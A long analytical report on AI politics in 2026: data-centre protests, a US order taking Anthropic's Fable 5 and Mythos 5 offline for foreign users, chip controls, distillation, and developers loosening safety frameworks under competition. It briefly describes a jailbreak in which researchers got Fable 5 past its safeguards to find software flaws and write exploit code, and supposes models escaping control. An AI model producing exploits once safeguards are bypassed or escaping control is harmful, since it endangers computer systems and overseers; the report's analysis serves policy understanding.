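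Some people do object to who gains from AI. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek that builders received tax breaks while voters paid more for electricity, which left people feeling that "these guys worked the system". Jan Maksymak, a protester in Warsaw, told Xinhua that AI companies use public resources to make larger profits and shift the costs onto society. He also complained that hardly anyone works in these "factories".

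One way to separate complaints about inequality from other complaints is to ask which would remain if everyone received an equal share of AI's profits. Complaints about noise and water shortages would remain, but anger about tax breaks would mostly disappear. Complaints about electricity prices are the hardest to classify because they are partly about inequality. A household might accept a bill that rose by $20 a month if its share of the profits were $50 a month.

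The New York legislature tried to deal with both kinds in its bill. According to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, the bill would have made large new data centres pay for home energy upgrades, local infrastructure and measures to protect water supplies, and it set rules on construction workers' wages. The Maine veto shows that some communities see a data centre as their chance to share in the gains from AI, and a ban there can deepen inequality.

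There may be more anger about inequality than people's stated complaints suggest. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* connects the backlash to record income inequality, low taxes on technology companies and billionaires' closeness to political leaders, and calls data centres "a convenient proxy" for larger debates. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) makes a similar claim about anxiety over jobs. This is plausible because a town can vote on a building permit but not on AI's effect on wages, so people may use the permit vote to express wider complaints.

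But the proxy theory is difficult to test, because almost any complaint about water could be interpreted as resentment of billionaires. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* argues instead that voters in 2026 wanted to protect the jobs, homes and time they already had. People with that motive can dislike AI without minding that others gain more from it. The safest conclusion is that protesters object mainly to local burdens, that a substantial part of the anger is about who bears the burdens and who profits, and that few protest out of fear of AI's dangers, although that fear apparently motivated the most serious attack.

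### Effects on rules, construction and lobbying

The new limits hardly cover model safety. New York's order requires regulators to write standards on energy, water and the environment. Ireland's new policy requires data centres to provide generating or storage capacity to match their demand, and to meet at least 80 per cent of that demand from additional renewable projects. A company could comply with both and still release a frontier model without testing it.

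New York's RAISE Act directly regulates AI safety by requiring developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislature passed it in June 2025, a year before the moratorium bill, so the protests of 2026 cannot have caused it. Alex Bores, one of its authors, later lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. This doesn't show that voters there rejected AI safety, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on it.

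It is uncertain how much the limits reduce construction and how much they move it elsewhere. Engelfried cites Data Center Watch research which found that local opposition stalled or defeated projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025. That total includes projects that were only delayed, and a developer whose project fails in one town can try another. Seattle's activists first organised to help communities in central Washington that were already facing proposals, and those communities are an obvious alternative for companies that can't build in the city. Milos Simic, a Serbian academic quoted by Xinhua, warns that concentrated demand can pass costs on to ordinary consumers, so a data centre that moves may cause the same grievance in its new location.

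Some projects continue despite local opposition. Ypsilanti Township passed a six-month moratorium on the large electrical works a planned data centre would need, and the local water board said it would refuse to supply data centres for up to a year. The University of Michigan still confirmed that it would build there. In Europe, national and local pressures conflict. The European Commission wants to at least triple the European Union's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly to depend less on foreign cloud companies. Nenad Stekic of the University of Belgrade expects more scrutiny of permits and slower building in some places, but no general halt.

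AI companies and their investors have also spent heavily on politics. Super PACs, which are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts, put $79 million of AI money into 68 congressional races, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor.

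Not all of this spending is a response to the backlash. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million, before data centres were a national issue, and it would oppose state AI laws even without protests. But the backlash seems to have changed how the money was used. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs changed tactics when they met opposition from both parties. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

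Some of the industry's money supported regulation. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards and spent about $15 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. After the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Stan also notes that most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races. The swing towards the Democrats is the simpler explanation, because Public First's Republicans should have done better than the others if voters had been rewarding support for safeguards.

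Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, nearly twice what the AI super PACs spent in total. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. That could make companies more willing to accept regulation, or lead them to lobby the federal government more quietly.

### Whether threats make developers more secretive

A company has good reason to say less about where its people and buildings are if its executives' home addresses appear on a list of targets. In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that Anthropic was building a system to monitor anti-AI activism. If the report is accurate, the system is the clearest sign in 2026 that a developer had become more guarded. But monitoring outsiders doesn't show that Anthropic withheld information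 about its models.

A developer can hide the location of a data centre and still let outside experts test every model that runs in it. That secrecy would harm safety if the caution behind it spread, for example if a company started to see its critics as security risks and stopped giving them access. This would be hard to detect because it could happen gradually and unannounced.

Secrecy can also cause protests. Anna Rzeznicka, who campaigns in Piaseczno, said residents learned of the construction only when the fences went up and the excavators arrived. If developers respond to such protests by announcing projects even later, the next community will have more reason to distrust them.

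### Does the backlash help or harm safety?

The best argument that it helps is that the protests have made politicians willing to use their power over AI developers. That power comes from being able to refuse the permits, electricity and water needed for the large data centres that frontier models depend on. A state that now asks how much water a data centre will consume could later ask who has tested the models trained there. Delay itself could also be useful. In Gan's model, a common limit on the computing power used for research made catastrophe far less likely.

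This argument has two weak points. First, local bans affect some developers more than others. They bind only companies that want to build in a particular place, so a company that already has large data centres loses less than a rival that needs new ones. Second, politicians would have to go from dealing with data centres' water use to requiring model testing, and public anger doesn't push them towards that. Congressional Republicans responded to the anger with the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to stop consumers and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. It didn't pass, but it would have removed one of the main reasons to oppose data centres without making any model safer.

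The best argument that the backlash harms safety is that it draws political attention to the wrong problem and makes a shared concern partisan. Newsweek found that the average Republican and Democrat in Congress held similar views on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They differed sharply only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on a scale from 1 (sceptical) to 5 (supportive). After $140 million of advertisements about data centres, Republicans may come to see any AI regulation as part of a Democratic campaign. Opponents of safety rules could also use the attack on Altman's home to discredit peaceful people who worry about extinction, because the accused man wrote about it.

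President Trump and technology companies make another version of this argument, that state rules let China catch up. It isn't convincing so far, because the United States is far ahead of China in computing power, and a one-year pause in a state with few very large sites can't have reduced that lead much. The lead could shrink if many states followed, but the effect on safety would depend on whether American developers were using their lead to be careful.

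Developers who expect limits might also hurry. New York's order exempts projects with completed applications, so a company that expects a similar order elsewhere has a reason to finish its application early. But rushing an application is very different from skipping a model's safety tests, and no case from 2025 or 2026 connects the two.

The backlash has probably made some kind of regulation more likely but has done almost nothing yet for safety rules. The strongest evidence that regulation has become more likely is the leaked Republican memo. Its writers were trying to protect the industry and had no reason to exaggerate the public's power to AI companies, unless they wanted those companies to spend more on Husted's race.

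All of this evidence has the weaknesses of any collection of reported cases. Journalists report arrests in Amsterdam but rarely report a planning meeting where nobody objects. Several of the most detailed accounts, including those by Engelfried and Slade and colleagues, come from outlets that support the movement and like to report its victories. Even simple totals differ, with Slade and colleagues counting 47 ballot measures and Bonatesta counting 41.

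Researchers also lack a comparison group. Ideally, they would measure what a ban does by comparing towns that narrowly approved one with towns that narrowly rejected one, because such towns should otherwise be much alike. Almost no towns narrowly rejected a ban in the November votes. The effect on developers is even harder to measure, because they all work under the same national mood and nobody can observe how carefully they would have tested their models in a year without protests.

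## What states did when they were denied access

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Governments around the world lost access to two frontier models on the same evening, and their reactions are some of the best evidence on whether unequal access leads to rivalry.

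### The order and its reversal

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 is for general use and has stronger safeguards against dangerous requests.

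The US government gave national security as its reason. It had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this to happen through a transparent process set out in law.

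Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but some outside experts agreed with its assessment. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read the Amazon report, thought the government's response was out of proportion, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions.

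Some critics suspected that the administration issued the order because of a grudge against Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it asked for contract terms that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. But two weeks after the order, OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request, according to *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (ABC News, 2026).

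About 200 organisations had been testing Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, and a few kept access to it. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names two of them, the American companies Dragos and Cisco. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described ENISA on 1 June only as "set to" get access, so it may never have used the model regularly. Britain had more to lose immediately. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers there had built Fable 5 into their work.

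Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations, and ENISA began testing it only in September. By then Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

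The reversal also came with conditions. Cyber Security News reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose malicious use. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. A foreign hospital that uses Fable 5 today therefore depends on a decision that the US government could reverse as suddenly as it did in June.

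### How allies tried to get access back

Britain spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. On 16 and 17 June, leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to American frontier models. The partners might be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron of France pushed for European access and discussed options with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that the United States would benefit too. She said the two sides use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected (The National, 2026).

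In their joint statement, the G7 leaders promised closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The trusted-partner scheme was still under discussion when the summit ended.

It is hard to tell whether this diplomacy helped to end the restrictions. Amodei met Trump at the summit, and Trump later said he no longer saw Anthropic as a security threat, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). But Anthropic was also training a new safeguard against the Amazon technique, and American customers wanted the models back as much as foreign ones did. The government's letter lifting the controls cited Anthropic's promises and a new assessment of the risk that dangerous users would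 obtain the models. The allies did not get Mythos 5 back at the same time as American companies, which suggests that their diplomacy was not decisive.

The EU nevertheless moved closer to the United States. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, while the US government was still restricting their access to frontier models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the EU also sent a delegation to prepare a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. A spokesman said that EU law was not up for negotiation.

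Joining Pax Silica doesn't guarantee access to models. The order applied to Britain, Japan, South Korea, Israel and India, even though all five were already members. Members may hope that belonging will help next time. Nikhil Narendran, an Indian lawyer quoted in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026), wants the alliance to become the basis for a transparent system in which trusted countries know what they will get. Jaspreet Bindra, a consultant quoted in the same article, warns that case-by-case approval turns access into a bargaining chip.

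### Announcements, budgets and buildings

In response to the order, two French politicians compared a country that relies on foreign AI to something others can unplug. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for more European computing power, a European market for AI, and an effort to attract foreign engineers.

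But most of the money and institutions that commentators connect with the order already existed.

| Government | Commitment | What it consists of | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million for domestic developers | Before the order |
| Canada and Germany | Sovereign Technology Alliance | Cooperation on advanced technologies | 14 February |
| European Union | Technological Sovereignty Package | A target of €422 billion in investment over a decade | 3 June |
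| Canada | AI for All | A $2.3 billion national strategy | 4 June |
| India | Annual sovereign AI fund | A proposal for ₹500 billion a year, not a budget | After the order |

*Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) gives the date of that alliance. *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* (The Next Web) describes the Canadian strategy, and *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (The Next Web) gives the Indian figure. Companies had started earlier too. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) described attempts in April to build alternatives to American and Chinese AI in countries from France to the United Arab Emirates.

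The order therefore cannot explain most of these programmes, though it may help protect them from the next round of budget cuts. Governments were already worried about depending on the United States. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) mentions unexpected tariffs and the American demand that Denmark surrender Greenland. Unequal access to AI worsened this distrust, and a survey of official speeches from June 2026 would probably overstate how much of it was about AI.

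The EU's €422 billion is a target for total investment, and the Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from. Its proposal would apply a strong European sovereignty standard to only about a tenth of cloud contracts, and the rest would be open to all suppliers. Britain's fund equals roughly four days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It could support several specialised companies, but it couldn't pay for a competitor to Fable 5.

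Building data centres is slower still. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that some British data centres face a fifteen-year wait for a grid connection, and that industrial electricity costs three times as much in Britain as in America. Six months is much too short to judge whether the order will lead any country to develop the ability to build frontier models.

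India's government made one of the fastest practical changes. It kept asking to join Project Glasswing, but S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at its IT ministry, said the government could not wait. The ministry began testing critical software with other models, which Krishnan considered 60 to 70 per cent as capable as Mythos. Companies in India, which is Anthropic's second-largest market by some industry estimates, also started looking more seriously at GLM-5.2 and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models. A company that changes models has to repeat its performance tests, retrain its staff and get new regulatory approval, so some that switched to a Chinese model would stay with it even after the American one came back.

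Other countries talked about pooling their resources. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power (an influential country that is not a superpower) can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some choice over their technology. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested sharing computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) still described middle powers as coming to realise that they needed to cooperate, which suggests that they had made little progress. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, supports AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", but does not commit anyone to sharing chips.

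Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, doubts that Europe should try to catch up. She told Nolan that closing a gap of a few percentage points might not justify the cost, and that Europe would do better with smaller models that need less electricity. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian developer, described to Axios a mixed approach that many governments seem to have chosen. They join Pax Silica, work with American companies where they can, and build alternatives where they can't.

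### Whether anyone became less careful

The order made Fable 5 more restrictive. Anthropic's new safeguard blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the US government earlier access to models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to test them, so outside review within the United States probably improved. But for more than two weeks, many people who find and fix software flaws had to work without the best tools.

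Other countries' review of frontier models may have got worse. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these models before release, and Cavanaugh and Singer write that it was the only body outside the United States with early access to the Mythos models. Then Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first, although comparable American organisations did get access. According to a Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

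Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called this a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, the country with the best models lost the help of one of the best groups of testers. British officials fear that American companies are becoming protectionist, but Anthropic has not explained its decision, so it is unclear whether pressure from the US government played a part. It may also be an isolated case, since AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, also around the start of September. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December, describes tests of OpenAI's next model with its safeguards off, which would be difficult without the company's help.

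Countries without frontier models become frightened and careless in the four-link argument. In this case, the possible harm to safety came instead from the country that has the models, which let fewer outsiders check them.

Some politicians in the countries that lost access argued against putting safety first. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of building its own AI. The French AI and Digital Council complained that talk of "existential risk" serves to justify withholding the best models. If more people come to see safety as an excuse for denying them technology, international safety rules will be harder to agree. The order partly caused that suspicion, because it was presented as a security measure but resulted in Americans getting Mythos 5 back first.

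There is little sign that being denied access led states to change their laws. *Canada's AI Playbook*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Canada has given up comprehensive AI legislation in favor of sovereign capacity and narrower laws. But the comprehensive bill had already died in January 2025, when Parliament was suspended.

The move to open-weight models is a more practical concern. A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse and add a new safeguard for every user, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 in under three weeks. If a copy of GLM-5.2 runs on a company's server in Mumbai, only that company can do this. Most such companies don't want to misuse a model, but each one that leaves a monitored service makes later safeguards a little less effective.

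### China and the chip controls

The United States has denied advanced AI chips to China for much longer. It introduced broad controls in October 2022 and has changed them many times since. These controls target a rival and restrict its ability to build AI, whereas the June order affected the use of finished models and lasted less than three weeks. The controls have become less consistent. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25 per cent of the sales. Ball found it absurd that an administration that favoured selling advanced chips to China would ban Britain from using American models.

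China retaliated by restricting its own exports. In December 2024, a day after a new round of American chip controls, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, shortly after the US government extended its trade restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. Within weeks he met President Xi Jinping, and the two sides suspended the newest measures for a year.

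These exchanges show that denying a rival technology can cause escalation, but also that both governments were willing to stop when it became expensive. They are also not purely a reaction to AI policy, because the two countries were fighting over tariffs at the same time. Neither government is known to have attacked the other's AI projects, so the preventive attacks that theorists worry about have not followed from four years of chip controls. (A covert attack might not be public knowledge.)

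Chinese developers have also found partial substitutes for American chips. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that its V4.1 Flash model was already serving substantial live traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Handling this traffic means running a finished model, which is easier than training one. Huawei's total output of computing power is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

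### Copying a model by using it

Another way to make up for a shortage of chips is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model's developer has already run the experiments that made those answers good, so whoever trains on them needs less computing power to reach a similar level.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling US models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China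 taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

The two sides also disagree about how much difference distillation makes. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the capability gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts suit the people giving them. If the official is right, shutting Chinese companies out of American models would noticeably widen the gap. If distillation is only one factor, shutting them out would widen the gap less, and American developers would still lose customers.

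The dispute weakens the distinction between using a frontier model and building one. A government content to let foreigners use a model may change its mind if using it helps them build a rival. Chip controls make distillation more attractive, and distillation gives the United States a reason to restrict models as well as chips. This cycle could continue for some time even if nobody wants a conflict. Tighter restrictions would also affect countries like India, whose companies mostly want to use the models for ordinary business.

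### The talks of September and November

The US and Chinese governments kept negotiating despite the accusation. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help if one side's AI project failed and that side had to decide whether the cause was an accident or sabotage.

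Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control", as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contained this promise. The promise would go further than the written agreement of November 2024, in which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

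None of these agreements limits how either country trains or tests a model, and nobody has described a way to check whether the other side is complying. They show only that rivals can still talk while one denies the other technology. Denial may even have helped, because the United States could offer to ease chip controls and China could offer rare earths in return. Fear of accidents with powerful AI could equally explain the talks, since both countries would fear them even without export controls.

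States that were denied access have mostly negotiated or turned to substitutes, with some economic escalation between the United States and China. US allies had little choice, because most of them have no frontier developer that could skip safety tests to catch up, and they depend on the United States for much besides AI. China could race to catch up, but the diplomatic record doesn't show whether its developers have become less careful, which would take evidence of how those companies behave.

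### Offers to share

Governments also offered to share AI in 2026, though some of the offers were closer to sales. The largest gathering was the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February. Its declaration took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for wider access to the basic resources AI needs. Delegates also discussed a coalition of middle powers. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that AI sovereignty was about a world order in which no single country could use the technology to dominate the others. India, the host, spoke for wider access but also used the summit to join one side's supply chain, Pax Silica.

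The United States offers other countries packages of American AI. From April 2026, groups of American companies could propose packages of hardware, data systems and models for foreign partners, according to the International Trade Administration. A country that buys one may get a data centre as well as the use of good models. But the purchase gives it little protection against another order like the one in June, because the chips and models still come from American companies.

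More generous proposals would share computing power, access to models or income with poorer countries. The closest precedent is Atoms for Peace, which President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations in December 1953. Under his plan, the United States would help other countries with civilian nuclear technology, and an international agency would make sure they did not use it for weapons. That agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), began work in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the idea into a formal bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

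The best-known failure of supply for peaceful use was in India. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India made plutonium in the reactor and used it in its first nuclear test in 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion.

Political scientists disagree about whether India was typical. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. Part of this pattern may exist because some countries already wanted a bomb and asked for civilian help as a first step.

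Nicholas Miller came to a different conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He agrees that nuclear power gives a country more of the skills it needs for a bomb, but finds that political effects largely offset this. A secret weapons programme is easier to detect in a country with a civilian nuclear programme, and a country that depends on foreign fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions. The two studies measure different things, since a country can receive help without running a power station. Together, they suggest that help is most dangerous when it goes to a threatened country and leaves the supplier with little influence afterwards.

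AI differs from nuclear power in two ways that affect how well a supplier can prevent misuse. Inspectors can weigh reactor fuel, and a country needs a large, specialised plant to turn spent fuel into material for a bomb, whereas attackers can use the same model that defenders use to find software flaws, without building anything. But a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can record every request and end the service in a minute, which Canada could not do with a reactor in India. The developer loses all of this control if it publishes the model's parameters.

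Sharing frontier models may reduce rivalry because a country that expects to keep using them, or to receive part of the income from them, has less to fear from another country winning the race. It also has something to lose if it breaks safety rules, so access can be a reward for accepting inspections. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help decide how to control frontier models, so that everyone applies similar standards instead of having them imposed. Because banks in one country depend on software from another, a European agency that uses Mythos to find a software flaw may also protect Americans.

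The argument against sharing is that these same abilities are dangerous in the wrong hands. Each new organisation with Mythos 5 has employees who might misuse it and computers from which a thief might steal the password. A country allowed only to use a model may learn to build one through distillation. Dennis and colleagues' warning about narrowing the gap between competitors also applies, because a competitor that is behind may decide that it can win if it gets help.

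The race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how these effects can cancel out. In that model, the leader's safety equals its capability gap divided by enmity, so a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.75 give a safety of 0.4. If sharing income reduces enmity to 0.5 without changing the gap, safety rises to 0.6. If the leader shares chips instead, and this reduces enmity to 0.5 but also shrinks the gap to 0.2, safety stays at 0.4.

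On this reasoning, a leader should prefer to share income and the use of models that it hosts itself. But since June 2026, other countries have had most reason to distrust this kind of sharing, because the leader can take it back. A country feels safest with its own chips and an open-weight model, which are the hardest to recall if sharing them turns out to be dangerous. A treaty might narrow this conflict by allowing a supplier to cut off access only for listed reasons and after notice. Even then, the supplier would want an exception for emergencies, and the US government regarded the Amazon report as one.

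## How AI developers have behaved under competition

Many AI developers have written down in advance when they would hold a model back. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for preventing catastrophes caused by advanced AI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that nine of the twelve set capability thresholds and that the company has to add safeguards when a model crosses one. Some of the policies also cover what the company may do if a rival is less careful.

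### What the policies allow if a rival is careless

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for its models. The company must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches "High" before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, but top management can reject its advice.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised to check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to stay more protective than the rival. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned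 with extreme risks from AI, criticised the update. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) links the change to growing pressure on companies to release models quickly.

Anthropic already had a similar provision. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that it would then be adding little to the risk. In that case it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's condition was looser because it didn't require a rival to release anything dangerous first. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that some precautions protect society only if all the relevant developers take them, and that its own adoption of the framework might depend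 on what the others did.

The argument that one more unsafe model adds little risk is stronger for some dangers than others. If criminals can already use a rival's model to plan an attack, a second model with the same abilities may not help them much. But a developer can also lose control of its own model, and a rival's carelessness doesn't make that less likely. Suppose each unprotected model has an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping and causing a disaster. The risk of a disaster is then 10 per cent with one model and 19 per cent with two, so the second adds nearly as much risk as the first.

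Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026. The original policy, from 2023, had promised to pause training whenever the company's safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the most demanding safeguards are now only recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. TIME reported that the company still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

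Anthropic's decision to weaken its safety commitments is the clearest documentary evidence that rivalry weakens such commitments, because the company gave competition as a reason. The decision also partly supports the idea that a lead allows caution, since the remaining promise depends on Anthropic having a lead, though Anthropic decides for itself whether it has one.

These clauses may soon matter in court as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, notes that new laws increasingly use such policies to hold companies to account. If a law requires a company to follow its own policy, a competitor clause in that policy could give the company a legal way out.

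### Shorter tests, late reports and three dismissals

The evidence that developers have actually cut precautions is scattered, and much of it comes from 2025. That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with months for earlier ones. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

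Competition is a likely cause of all three cases, but not the only possible one. OpenAI was automating many of its tests, and an automated test can check the same things in less time. Google described its release as experimental. A late report is also less serious than a missing test, because the company may have run every test on time and been slow to write up the results. A case meets the strict definition of racing only if the company gave up a precaution in order to be first, and outsiders rarely have enough information to tell.

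Testing can also get worse without anyone deciding to shorten it. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but argued that the company's process for making such decisions was breaking down and might lead to the wrong decision on the next major model.

According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

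In the second, more serious dispute, OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

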